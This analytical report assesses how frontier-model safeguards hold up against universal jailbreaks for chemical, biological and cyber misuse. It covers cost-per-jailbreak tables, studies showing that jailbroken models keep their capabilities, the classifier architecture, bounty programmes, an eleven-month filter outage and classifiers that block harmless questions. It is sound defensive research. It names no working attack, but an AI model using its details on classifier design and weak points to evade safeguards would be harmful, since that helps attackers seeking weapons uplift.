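Running every attack on every question would have cost too much, so the team tested in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight questions in a subject, then on at least half of another 24. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 questions and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 54 (75%). This is stricter than Anthropic's definition, under which 37 would be enough.

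Three automated graders scored each answer. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it complied with the request, addressed the question and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist for that question. These criteria matter especially for OpenAI's models, because a cruder grader could misclassify one of their safe completions as a jailbreak.

The results differed greatly between companies. Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The expert's 500 combinations did much better, with 385 universal on Grok in at least one subject and 231 on Gemini. Neither set produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any subject. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had also withstood every attack.

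For biological weapons, though, the difference between companies mostly disappears. Timm and colleagues estimated what it would cost an attacker with their tools to find one universal jailbreak in each subject by random search:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
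| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Random search did not find a universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models. The expert's combinations produced none for Grok 4.5 either, although they had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The average costs of $58 and $278 are for random-search jailbreaks that were universal in at least one of the five subjects, but none were universal in biology. A tester who drew a conclusion about biology from Grok's unsafe answer to a chemistry question would repeat the mistake FAR.AI made with sarin a year earlier.

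Gleave offered two explanations for the difference, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The first is that developers all started with biology, and safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. The second is that biology has a clearer line between dangerous and harmless questions. In chemistry, the agents are named in international treaties, and the sensitive part is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industrial chemistry. The first explanation is more worrying because it implies that Google and SpaceXAI knew how to build such safeguards but had not yet extended them to other weapons.

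Some of the protection comes from blocking harmless questions. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. A developer can accept such blocking more easily in biology than in programming, where harmless and harmful requests look alike and the customers bring in much of the revenue.

### What a null result leaves open

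The $14,200 in the table is a statistical lower limit on the expected cost of finding a biology jailbreak by trying random combinations. When 1,000 random combinations all fail, there is a 95% chance that fewer than about three in every 1,000 would work, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try more than 300 before finding one. Timm and colleagues converted that number of attempts into dollars. The limit does not apply to an attacker who searches differently, and they caution that the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices.

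Timm and colleagues tried only 1,500 of the more than 100 million combinations that the 67 techniques can form. More importantly, they left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, which are the ones that scored zero. They present the test as a minimum standard that can show a model is insecure but not that it is secure.

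In the *STACK* paper, McKenzie and colleagues built a layered defence from freely available models and tested it with a set of plainly harmful questions. Three existing attacks failed on every question. An attack the team designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time, for about $1,000 of computing, not counting the cost of trial and error. Testing only the existing attacks would have made the defence look perfect on those questions. Commercial safeguards are more sophisticated, so the 71% figure does not carry over to Fable 5.

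The automatic grading is another reason for caution, especially in biology. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 20 of the 60 real biology jailbreaks (33%), compared with 11% in cyber. If the graders missed a third of all harmful biology answers, a jailbreak that worked on every question would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test.

The real effect is probably smaller than that. The graders are more likely to miss borderline answers than complete ones, and the ten universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 show that an attack could pass. But the grading may still explain some of the apparent strength of biology safeguards in Grok and Gemini. This objection applies less to the zeros for Claude and GPT, because staff also read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks.

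The test also counted only universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI would not have counted an attack that worked on 60% of the biology questions, even though that attack would be universal by Anthropic's definition. It also would not have counted an attack that reliably answered a single crucial question. Gleave suggested in the interview that people may underrate such narrow jailbreaks. They matter most for the expert attacker in OpenAI's threat model.

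One result suggests that specialists can succeed where the leaderboard's attacks failed. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks before release, but UK AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI then found no universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible because FAR.AI tested inexpensive combinations of known techniques on the repaired model, while UK AISI had experts attack earlier versions. A zero in biology could likewise mean that the model resists everyone, or only people who rely on known techniques.

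## How much a jailbroken model can still do

The tests described so far mostly counted how often a jailbreak drew a harmful answer, and few measured how good the answer was. Part of Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 was that most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse (claim (d)), so an attacker who got past the safeguards would still get poor help. In May 2025 there was little evidence for this, but what there was supported it. A year later, Anthropic's own researchers found that jailbreaks reduced its strongest models' performance only slightly, and advised developers not to rely on the reduction.

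### How testers measure the loss

Researchers usually compare a jailbroken model with a helpful-only model, which has the same knowledge but no safeguards. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Kristina Nikolić and three colleagues, defines the tax as the share of the helpful-only model's accuracy that is lost after a successful jailbreak. If the helpful-only model gets 80% of questions right and the jailbroken one gets 60%, the tax is 25%. The measure excludes failed jailbreaks, so a blocked question doesn't count as a wrong answer.

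The cheapest way to get such figures is to give the model a multiple-choice exam with and without the jailbreak, but the questions are usually harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones. Graders can instead score long answers to forbidden questions against a rubric that lists the details a good answer should contain. Trials with people address the real concern most directly, because they test whether someone does better with the jailbroken model than without it. However, these trials are slow and expensive, so the groups tend to be small.

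### The graded answers

Anthropic used rubrics in its public challenge about chemical weapons. It built each checklist from details that helpful-only answers often repeated, such as a particular temperature. Anthropic then compared the average score of the jailbroken answers that passed with the average for helpful-only answers:

| Question | Score needed to pass | Jailbroken answers | Helpful-only answers | Jailbroken as share of helpful-only |
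|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

On question 5, the jailbroken answers averaged 5.1 points, 41% lower than the helpful-only average of 8.6. But participants needed only 5 points to pass, and Anthropic pointed out that they moved on to the next question as soon as they passed. On six of the eight questions, the jailbroken average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark, so those averages mostly reflect where Anthropic set it. They don't show whether participants could have reached 7 points on question 5 if Anthropic had required that many.

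Question 6 is better evidence of a real loss, because participants averaged two points more than they needed and still fell far below the helpful-only score. On question 2, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the helpful-only ones, probably because the comparison leaves out jailbroken answers that failed but includes weak helpful-only ones.

The rubrics also measure how closely an answer resembles the helpful-only model's answers, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. An answer earns a point for repeating a mistake that model often makes, and might earn none for a correct but unusual method.

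### The trial with 24 novices

Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, planned how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. They had up to 16 hours, and experienced biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbroken model did no better than the internet-only group.

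With only eight people in each group, a difference has to be large to be statistically significant, so the trial is fair evidence that people got much less from the jailbroken model than from the helpful-only one. But it could easily have missed a moderate benefit over the internet. If the scores in each group had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the two averages were equal, the true difference could still be about 16 points either way, at 95% confidence. In Anthropic's planning trial with Opus 4, the unguarded model added 38 points to the internet-only score, so a jailbroken model could have kept about two-fifths of a benefit that size without a trial this small detecting it.

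Small groups were normal in human uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic's standard trial has eight to ten people per group.

Participants in the trial also had difficulty at first reaching the models and the jailbreak tool, so Anthropic gave the jailbreak group three days and the other groups two. The extra day may have been too much or too little to make up for the difficulty. Anthropic helped anyone who reported errors and confirmed that the tool produced answers about virology, but some participants may have lost patience with the tool and used it less.

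It is also unclear how much of the difference came from bad answers. The safeguards may still have blocked some questions, which would have made the group do worse even if every answer it received was excellent. The combined effect of blocked questions and bad answers is useful to know, but Anthropic presented the result as evidence that the jailbreak had damaged the model's capabilities. It correctly added that this "should not be assumed to apply to all jailbreaks", since the trial tested only one.

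In Anthropic's later benchmark tests, some jailbreaks reduced a model's abilities much more than others. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. The company called the variation "concerning" because attackers could probably find jailbreaks that preserved more of the model's abilities.

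### The 2026 study

In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that models can keep their capabilities when jailbroken. The team applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models five multiple-choice tests, mainly on biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional red-teamers, including British and American government institutes. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score.

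The table shows two of the tests, WMDP's biology questions and GPQA Diamond, and the average share of the normal score that each model lost over all five:

| Model | WMDP biology, normal | WMDP biology, jailbroken | GPQA Diamond, normal | GPQA Diamond, jailbroken | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 55% | 65% | 39% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 86% | 74% | 70% | 51% | 24% |
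| Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 78% | 74% | 57% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 89% | 82% | 83% | 69% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 89% | 84% | 86% | 71% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 90% | 88% | 92% | 87% | 8% |

Stronger models lost less performance when jailbroken. Most of Opus 4.6's loss at maximum reasoning came from one test, on molecular cloning, where its score fell from 97% to 73%. It lost an average of about three points on the other four tests.

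The loss in performance also depended on the type of jailbreak. Nineteen of the 28 put the question into some kind of code, which weaker models often failed to read. Stronger models handled the codes better, though a few codes still hurt the performance of all of them considerably. Other jailbreaks, such as role-play, generally had little effect on the performance of Sonnet 4 and stronger models. Performance fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall.

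Most of these jailbreaks would not have helped an attacker, because Anthropic's current classifier caught them. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models in the study that run under ASL-3: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some elaborate codes got past the classifier on 52–92% of the prompts but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The strongest method got past it on 92–100% of the prompts and reduced ability by less than 5% on all three models. Versions of this method that evaded the classifier more often did no more damage to the answers than the other versions did.

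The team concluded that safety cases, developers' arguments that a model is safe enough to use, "should not rely on a meaningful capability degradation from jailbreaks". This advice is more credible because it weakens their own employer's argument.

The 92–100% figure is the share of exchanges that the classifier did not block, and an unblocked exchange could still contain a refusal or a useless answer. The team measured accuracy separately, on harmless questions, and assumed that the results would carry over to harmful ones. It did not report how accurate the model's answers to the 25 harmful prompts were.

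Multiple-choice tests can also make the loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both scores raises the loss for standard Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond from 17% to 25%. Some of the tests are probably also too easy. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models now score close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Even Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considers safe enough for its baseline protections, gets 82% on the WMDP questions.

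Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks cut the model's scores by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% on the exams. The strongest method also did much worse on these tasks than on the exams, but the team had adapted it only crudely and thought a real attacker would do better.

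### What remains of the 2025 claim

The study doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, which the team did not test. Sonnet 4, released on the same day, lost 24% on average and Opus 4.5 lost 12%, so Opus 4 would probably have fallen between them. The classifier was also a later version, and UK AISI's researchers did not publish the strongest method until 2026. Answering a multiple-choice exam is also much easier than writing the plan required of the 24 novices, so a jailbreak that barely lowers a model's exam score could still make it much worse at the plan.

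Most jailbreaks do make weaker models less capable. But most took almost nothing away from Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning on four of the five tests, so the claim that a typical jailbreak degrades the model is false there.

The jailbreak to worry about is the best one available, not the typical one, because an attacker can choose which to use. Anthropic had some warning of this from *The Jailbreak Tax*, which came out a month before Opus 4. According to Zhu and colleagues, the paper found that jailbreaks reduced models' performance by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 90%, though it tested older models without Anthropic's new safeguards.

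The ability a jailbroken model keeps matters more than the percentage it loses. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Anthropic runs Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, so an attacker would still have a model at least as able, on these tests, as one the company thought it had to protect. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a newer model, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

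In February 2026, Anthropic still cited the lower quality of jailbroken models' answers as a reason to worry less about attackers who find a private jailbreak. The May study removes most of that reassurance for the models it covered. It also means that fewer public jailbreaks degrade answers enough for Anthropic to leave them out of its forecast.

### Whether a novice would notice a wrong answer

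Even a small loss of accuracy could matter to someone who can't tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a project needs 30 correct answers. If the unguarded model is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 30 are right is about 4%. If a jailbreak reduces accuracy by 5%, to 85.5%, the chance falls to about 1%. This calculation assumes that any error ruins the project and that the user never catches one, so it understates the chances of an attacker who can repeat a failed step. In this example, the model's ordinary mistakes would be a bigger obstacle than the extra ones caused by the jailbreak.

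Novices seem to be bad at catching errors. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Most of those with AI tried to verify what the models told them, yet when they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. People without AI were right about 35% of the time when they were that sure.

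The participants also wasted much of the help. On one molecular biology test, novices using AI scored 25%, while AI models alone scored 49%. That is a larger loss than the average jailbreak caused in any model Zhu and colleagues tested.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer can stop a novice more effectively than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to try another way. If so, a jailbreak that produces confident errors might waste months of an attacker's time. In the same study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. This is not evidence against the ASL-3 guards, because the tasks were dual-use biology, much of which those guards allow, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

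*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much novices could have done with no safeguards in the way. In this laboratory trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use leading models, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

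The models in the trial may still have helped. People with AI tended to get further through the individual steps, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial had more than six times as many participants as Anthropic's, but so few of them completed the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. It also tested models from mid-2025, and later models make fewer mistakes.

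Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the background to recognise a wrong answer or to know what to ask next. Degraded answers therefore protect least against the expert attacker in OpenAI's threat model.

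## Bounties, patches and other responses by the developers

In 2025, Anthropic forecast that after release, people searching the internet would rarely find a highly effective universal jailbreak, and it said it could often repair a jailbreak in 1–10 days. Its later records suggest that the forecast held, at least until February 2026, but that repairs were slower than planned. They also show a failure unrelated to jailbreaks: for eleven months, the biology classifiers did not run on the conversations of about 50,000 contractors. OpenAI made no numerical forecasts, so its record is harder to judge.

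### The first nine months

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since it launched the safeguards in May 2025. The forecast had allowed for one to be available on up to 73 days a year, and Anthropic had counted no such days. Habryka, a persistent critic of the company's safety policy, also accepted in early 2026 that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak.

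Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence firms to search the dark web and black markets for jailbreaks. The firms had found no universal jailbreaks in private spaces either. Anthropic admitted that this result was hard to interpret, because the firms may not have got into the places where people trade them.

Anthropic learned of jailbreaks privately, through its bounty and outside testers. By February it had fixed all but the latest, which it was still working on. It said the jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped" and promised to return to the subject in its next risk report. It did not say how many jailbreaks there were or how long any repair took.

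This counts against the claim about 1–10 days, but doesn't clearly refute it. Anthropic had claimed only that it could "often" be that fast, and a few very slow repairs could have disappointed it even if the rest were quick. Anthropic also sets its priorities partly by whether a jailbreak is public. If only one tester knows a method, Anthropic can take time to find a repair that doesn't block more legitimate biology. It might fix a public jailbreak much faster, but it had none to test this on.

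Slow repairs of private jailbreaks did not affect the forecast, but a single jailbreak that leaked and still worked 90 days later would disprove it. The forecast's clean record therefore depended partly on testers keeping their jailbreaks private.

It also depended on nobody else finding the same flaws. Anthropic noted that many of the private jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, and found this mildly reassuring because one repair might fix several of them. But the overlap also makes it more likely that two people searching separately will find the same flaw, and the second could be an attacker who finds it before the developer has repaired it.

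### The monitoring that Anthropic set aside

In May 2025, Anthropic listed four ways it might learn of a jailbreak that had got past all its defences: the bounty, threat intelligence, red-teaming and offline monitoring of stored conversations. Only offline monitoring covered ordinary users' activity on Claude. Anthropic expected it to identify jailbreaks in real use and perhaps to measure how often people discovered them.

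By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" searching stored conversations for jailbreaks. This hardly affects the forecast, because a search engine is better for finding public jailbreaks. It matters more for Anthropic's judgment that an attacker is unlikely to find a private jailbreak and use it for weeks, because an attacker who tells nobody won't show up in bounty reports or on a forum but might show up in stored conversations.

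Anthropic may have partly changed its mind since. In a post about Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it named offline monitoring as one of the model's layers of protection. In May 2026, it also announced a project to improve how it retains data for certain future models, for safety reasons.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users in these cases worked with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A case of biological misuse does not necessarily mean that anyone bypassed the safeguards, since Haiku 4.5 and some older models run without ASL-3 protections.

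### What the bounty pays for

Anthropic has raised its top payment for a universal jailbreak several times. It offered $15,000 in *Model safety bug bounty* (August 2024) and $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which covered a system it had not yet released. The top payment was $26,000 when Opus 4 came out and $45,000 by February 2026.

In 2025 Anthropic justified the $26,000 by assuming that a skilled red-teamer would need about 50 hours, or $520 an hour. At that rate, $45,000 pays for about 87 hours. Anthropic might have raised the amount because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or just because it wanted more people to look. An average of more than 100 hackers a month had been active since May 2025.

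Anthropic runs the program through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Approved hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a special copy of the model, and Anthropic can watch their attempts and use them for training. They may use the copy only to try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions that the safeguards should block. An automatic grader decides whether the answers are informative enough. Partial successes earn smaller payments, which gives hackers a reason to report a method before it works on all eight questions.

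The small number of questions makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a method works on 80% of biology questions, far more than the majority that Anthropic's definition of "universal" requires. If a hacker tries each of the eight questions once, the method will work on all of them only about 17% of the time. Hackers can retry and adapt, so the real chance is higher, but a method that fails to win the bounty could still be very useful to an attacker.

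The safeguards may also improve mostly on the eight questions that many people attack. Anthropic could check this by trying the successful methods on new questions.

People outside the program can use Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form to report universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. The form's scope matches the classifiers' original focus on biology, so a jailbreak that drew out information only about nerve agents would not qualify.

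### What secrecy costs

There are strong reasons for the non-disclosure agreement. If a hacker published a working universal jailbreak, anyone could use it until Anthropic patched it, and the patches were slow. The agreement also lets Anthropic show the people who sign it questions about biological weapons that it wouldn't want to post online.

But the forecast counts only public jailbreaks, and the bounty pays people to keep theirs private. A hacker who might have posted a method for attention can now earn up to $45,000 by reporting it instead. The bounty therefore makes the forecast more likely to come true without making the classifiers any stronger. Keeping methods private benefits the public, since amateur attackers can't copy a method they never see. It also means that a lack of public jailbreaks is weak evidence about how hard the model is to break.

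Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing how many universal jailbreaks hackers reported, how long each repair took, and how often two people reported the same flaw. Anthropic knows all of this, and the hackers know some of it but have agreed not to discuss it. Anthropic redacted parts of its February account of the bounty and the jailbreaks for public safety. That is reasonable for the jailbreak methods, but publishing the median repair time seems unlikely to help a terrorist, unless it was long enough to encourage him to look for a jailbreak.

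By contrast, HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000 after the earlier public challenge of February 2025, and describes what kind of success each one had. Biology questions on a released model call for more discretion than that challenge did, but Anthropic could still publish the same kind of information about them.

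FAR.AI reported its biology jailbreak of Opus 4 privately and later published the success rate. In September 2025, Anthropic disclosed that British and American government testers had found universal jailbreaks, which it used to improve its safeguards. These disclosures show that private universal jailbreaks existed, but not how many others there were.

### The rebuilt classifiers

Anthropic's main technical response was Constitutional Classifiers++, a new design published in January 2026. The older system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and the output classifier checked the answer without the question. The new design replaced both with an "exchange classifier" that checked the answer together with the question. This caught more attacks but took about 50% more computation.

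The team then reduced the computation required in two steps. First, it put a small classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% to the large one for a decision. Because the small classifier never refuses anything itself, it can tolerate many false alarms.

The second step was to use *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. The model already produces this activity as it runs, so a probe adds almost no computation. In the final version, a probe checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier.

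Red-teamers attacked each version with eight target questions on CBRN weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
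| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final system with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Anthropic reports in its summary of the work that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. In a month of testing on Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of harmless requests, down from 0.38%. The paper also gives a 40-fold reduction in cost, but this is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive version.

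Cheap guards help security too, because a developer can run them on more models, or spend the savings on stronger ones.

The gain in robustness is less certain than it appears from the table. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The improvement is probably real, since reading the question and answer together fixes a known weakness, but its size can't be measured from one vulnerability.

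Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak of the final system, meaning that no attack had drawn detailed answers to all eight questions. But the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of target questions, so the one high-risk vulnerability, which drew answers to at least six of the eight, counts as one.

Nobody in the bounty got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. However, according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of it, which took substantial effort and automated tools.

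Anthropic claimed in 2025 that universal jailbreaks take skilled people a long time to find. The four attacks that got answers to all eight questions despite the older guards took 27 hours on average, by the red-teamers' own estimates. That is less than the 33-hour minimum that Anthropic had cited from its public challenge, and about half the 50-hour average. The older guards had the same basic design as those on Opus 4 at launch. Self-reported hours are rough, and 27 hours is still a lot of work, but the 2025 figures look somewhat too high for experienced attackers. The one attack that got all eight answers past the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

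The think tank CNAS (2026) credited Anthropic with progress but pointed out that red-teamers still found non-universal jailbreaks and that stronger methods were coming. UK AISI developed one such method in February 2026, and it reliably got past Anthropic's classifier in Zhu and colleagues' study.

### Machines do better than the bounty hunters

In 2025, UK AISI's testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. By October 2026, Anthropic had its own automated red-teaming system. In an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic compared this system with the bounties it had run on its biology classifiers between April and September.

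The system attacked three generations of the classifiers with the same eight questions. Across the 24 pairings of question and classifier, it beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

The times aren't directly comparable, because bounty hunters work part-time and the automated system may have run many attempts at once. Anthropic also did not say how much inside knowledge the system had, or whether any of its attacks worked on all eight questions. Even so, if the system found better attacks within two days, the people in the bounty had left a lot undiscovered, and their failures were weaker evidence of the classifiers' strength than Anthropic had assumed.

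Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had already suggested something similar. Reviewing the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) said the most striking part of its discussion of classifiers was how much better UK AISI was at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He doubted that even UK AISI was near the limit of what was possible.

Automation should help the defender at first, since Anthropic can attack a new classifier before releasing it and train on the attacks that succeed. But the advantage lasts only while attackers lack comparable tools. An amateur biologist who could never have earned the bounty alone might be able to run a program that finds a qualifying jailbreak. In the same roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

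### The contractors without classifiers

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The company had promised an update on repair times, but neither Mowshowitz's discussion of the report's classifier section nor The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives any. Both describe a more serious problem, contractor chats that ran without the bioweapon filters.

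From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where paid outside contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

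The contractors outnumbered the users whom Anthropic had knowingly exempted from the classifiers by almost five to one, excluding users of its product for US government staff. In February 2026, Anthropic was regularly testing whether the classifiers blocked the same content on its own service and two cloud providers. The tests did not cover the contractors' platforms, which Anthropic had not thought of as a source of risk.

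After Anthropic found the gap, it had a model search every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the others came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The model could have missed something in 133 million exchanges, but the review makes it fairly unlikely that anyone exploited the gap at length.

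In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work for about two weeks, without the biology classifiers. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic learned of this from a tip and ended the access within 90 minutes.

None of this contradicts Anthropic's forecast as worded, because nobody could have found the gap by searching for "jailbreak". But in both 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic wrote that if its output guards went down and its models answered harmful questions, it would treat this as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" having a universal jailbreak available. It expected such periods to be rare, but this one lasted eleven months for 50,000 people.

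Anthropic corrected its February assessment, raising its estimate of the risk its models had posed then from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. Mowshowitz concluded that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, there was a good chance they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

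### OpenAI's private campaigns

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI expected its bug bounty and repair programme to deal with public jailbreaks. However, *Safety Bug Bounty*, which sets out the rules of OpenAI's public scheme, excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, which researchers have to apply to join. These have covered biological content in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

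OpenAI has good reason to keep ordinary jailbreaks out of its public bounty, since paying for every petrol-bomb recipe would fill its time with reports that reveal little about the dangers it cares most about. But someone who finds a universal biology jailbreak between OpenAI's campaigns can't count on a reward. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to harm and it can fix them, but it decides case by case. Anthropic's standing bounty and public form give such a person a clearer reason to report the method and keep it confidential.

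OpenAI's record on repairs consists mostly of individual cases. It fixed flaws that UK AISI and FAR.AI reported, which is good evidence that it acts on reports. But it set no deadline for repairs, so even a slow one would not break a promise. Anthropic admitted, in vague terms, that its repairs were slower than it had hoped, and it could do so only because it had set a target.

### A scale for severity

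Developers, testers and governments also lack a shared way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. This caused trouble in June 2026, when a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to the US export control. According to Willison, the jailbreak concerned finding and fixing software flaws, which defenders do every day.

Whether this was a jailbreak depends on which flaws the model found. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to fix known flaws. It mostly tolerates the model finding flaws that other models could also find, although its classifiers block many such requests as a precaution. It aims to stop the model from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find. The same trick could therefore expose a dangerous ability or only get past an overcautious classifier.

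When it restored the model worldwide, Anthropic proposed a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score comes from four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks does it work on?
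- **Ease of weaponization:** once someone has the method, how much skill and effort does it take to use?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the method?

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total of the four scores determines a minimum level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example when it has no quick fix, but can't lower it. SecurityBrief UK reports that one of the company's examples of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

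Anthropic wrote the scale for cybersecurity, so applying it to biology is only an analogy. FAR.AI's test of Opus 4 is the best case to try, because its results are unusually well documented. The jailbreak would score high on breadth, because it drew harmful answers to 79 of 100 questions. It would probably also score high on ease of weaponization, since a language model could reword the questions that failed at first. It would score zero on discoverability, because the draft scale gives a zero to any method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

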